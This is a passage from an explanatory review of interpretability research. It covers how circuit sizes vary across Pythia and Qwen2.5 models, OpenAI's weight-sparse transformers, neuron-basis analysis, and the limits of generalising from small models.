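Researchers often expect circuits to become more spread out as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested this by disabling heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table gives the number of heads this took in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. The factual questions are ones that every model in the family could answer:

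| Model | Indirect objects | Copying a repeated sequence | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh's text also gives a figure of eight. Pythia-160M couldn't do the copying task in the first place.)

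Models from different families differ far more than models of different sizes within a family. The apparent effect of size in Pythia also depends on the choice of questions. When Venkatesh used only the facts that every model in the family knew, the number of heads fell and then rose as size increased. When all the facts that each model knew were used, the number fell steadily, from 135 to 36 to 4.

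Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. This sharing also makes the counts hard to compare. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of values (the information that heads pass on to other tokens), so disabling one set affects six heads, while the same operation in Pythia affects one. The families also differ in training data and methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that separating the effects of these from those of the architecture would require matched models.

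In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for indirect objects and facts was in the first layer, where damage can spoil the input to every later layer. The experiment shows that the head is necessary in these models, but not that it is sufficient on its own. The control experiments disabled heads in other layers, so they don't rule out this broader damage.

### Small models trained to have readable circuits

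OpenAI instead trained models whose circuits would be easy to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a concept is less likely to be spread over many neurons. An MoE, by contrast, has very few weights that are exactly zero.

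The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained an on–off switch for every neuron and channel in the model, with a penalty on the number left on. Any neuron or channel switched off was held at its average value. They then counted the remaining connections.

One circuit that closes strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the mark the model produces. Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient for its task by holding everything outside it at its average, which preserved performance. They tested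 whether it was necessary by disabling it, which severely damaged performance.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction error on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues widened their models without adding nonzero weights, so that each neuron had fewer on average, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Allowing more nonzero weights also improved prediction but made the circuits larger.

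The researchers have not managed to keep the circuits in their sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones.

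To connect readable models with ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one. They added "bridges" that translate the vectors inside one model into those of the other at each stage. The training objective rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded hybrids, which ran part of the computation in each model, for matching the dense model's predictions.

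The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model contains information corresponding to parts of the sparse circuit. But the training forced the two models to correspond, so the results don't show that sparse and dense models form the same circuits when trained separately.

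Other researchers have since extended this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models each have an identifiable role, unlike those in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines models with 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights, 10% of the total. Conclusions about these models' circuits depended on how the circuits were extracted and compared.

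### Neurons as a common unit

The measured size of a circuit depends on whether one counts heads, connections or single weights, so comparing models requires a common unit. Feed-forward neurons are an obvious candidate, but many researchers had abandoned them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. They turned instead to features that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, learns from the model's activity. With such features, an apparent difference between a small and a large model could come from the second network.

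Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name John in both cases, which matches the Gospel's author and the tool, John the Ripper.

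Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A circuit can therefore be spread over many parts and still be readable, so the number of parts is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand.

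*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports using neurons. It found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of learned features, and that about 100 neurons control subject–verb agreement.

What a neuron represents may still change with a network's size. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that image-recognition networks over a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. A single neuron in the smaller networks might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also attributes the unreadable last layer of an older network to its architecture. Nearly all the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret when the architecture was improved but the size and training data stayed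 the same. The essay presents its conclusions as a working hypothesis, and its estimates for language models come from preliminary audits.

A larger language model can use a smaller share of its neurons and still leave researchers with far more of them to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their loss may rise by only 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5% in the 27-billion-parameter one. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number needed also rose in the other three dense families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

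### What a small model can and cannot establish

*Position* (2025) is more optimistic about small models than these results justify. It calls on leading AI developers to release small versions of their models, and argues that findings from small models reliably generalise because models' internal representations become more alike as they grow and their abilities improve smoothly. Neither trend determines which components a model uses for a task. The retrained versions of GPT-2 small had the same architecture and almost the same accuracy as the original, but used fewer heads than it did.

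One small model is enough to show that an architecture allows a particular structure. The nine-connection circuit proves that a transformer can close strings in a simple, readable way, and Cook and colleagues' network proves that a modular network can route harder tasks through larger experts.

A small model can also show that a constraint is sufficient to produce the structure in that setting, given a suitable comparison. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same prediction error, so the sparse models' smaller circuits weren't simply a sign of weaker performance. Cook and colleagues compared their three constraints with a baseline. But a constraint that works in one setting may fail in another, and OpenAI's method has already run into difficulty at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

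Circuits found in small models can also suggest mechanisms to look for in larger ones. One of OpenAI's sparse models determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the signal. If one open bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, the average is 0.1 after 10 tokens and 0.01 after 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists correctly if they were long enough, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Studying the small model therefore gave researchers a specific prediction they could test on a larger one without examining its internals, though the shared mistake doesn't prove that the models use the same circuit.

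Small models are also useful for testing a method, because researchers can train them in ways that let them know the right answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. By disabling components, they first confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. They then applied their method, which correctly identified different circuits with different functions. Without this check, the method's failure to find separate mechanisms for common and rare words in Pythia might only have meant that it couldn't detect them. However, a method that works on a small transformer may still miss weaker or more widely spread differences in a large one.

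Finding a structure in a constrained model doesn't show that it would arise without the constraint. In OpenAI's comparison, the dense models did the same tasks with circuits 16 times larger, so the compact circuits depended on the constraint. Likewise, showing that ordinary large MoEs form pathways requires evidence from those models.

Results from a small model also can't show how common or how large a structure will be elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to work through by hand because the circuits looked simple. That was a reasonable way to find out whether full explanations are possible, but it makes the three a poor sample even of the circuits in those models. Size is just as hard to extrapolate. The number of neurons needed per token grew 20-fold across Gemma 3 and only 1.4-fold across Granite, though Granite's range of model sizes was also much narrower.

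A circuit's specific components are the least likely to carry over to a larger model. In Qwen2.5, the attention head that mattered most for identifying indirect objects was in the last layer of the smallest model but the first layer of the two larger ones. Researchers looking for a known circuit in a larger model therefore have to search for components by what they do, as Tigges and colleagues did, rather than by their position.

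Small models sometimes lack the circuits found in larger ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced the circuits that language models use to store and retrieve information in an external memory. The circuits were absent at 0.6 billion parameters, and a group of features shared by two memory systems appeared only at 4 billion and above. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when it had to answer with a letter, barely better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. The smaller version also failed a test that required no factual knowledge, only choosing the letter next to a given word, so studying it would not have revealed the correct-letter heads.
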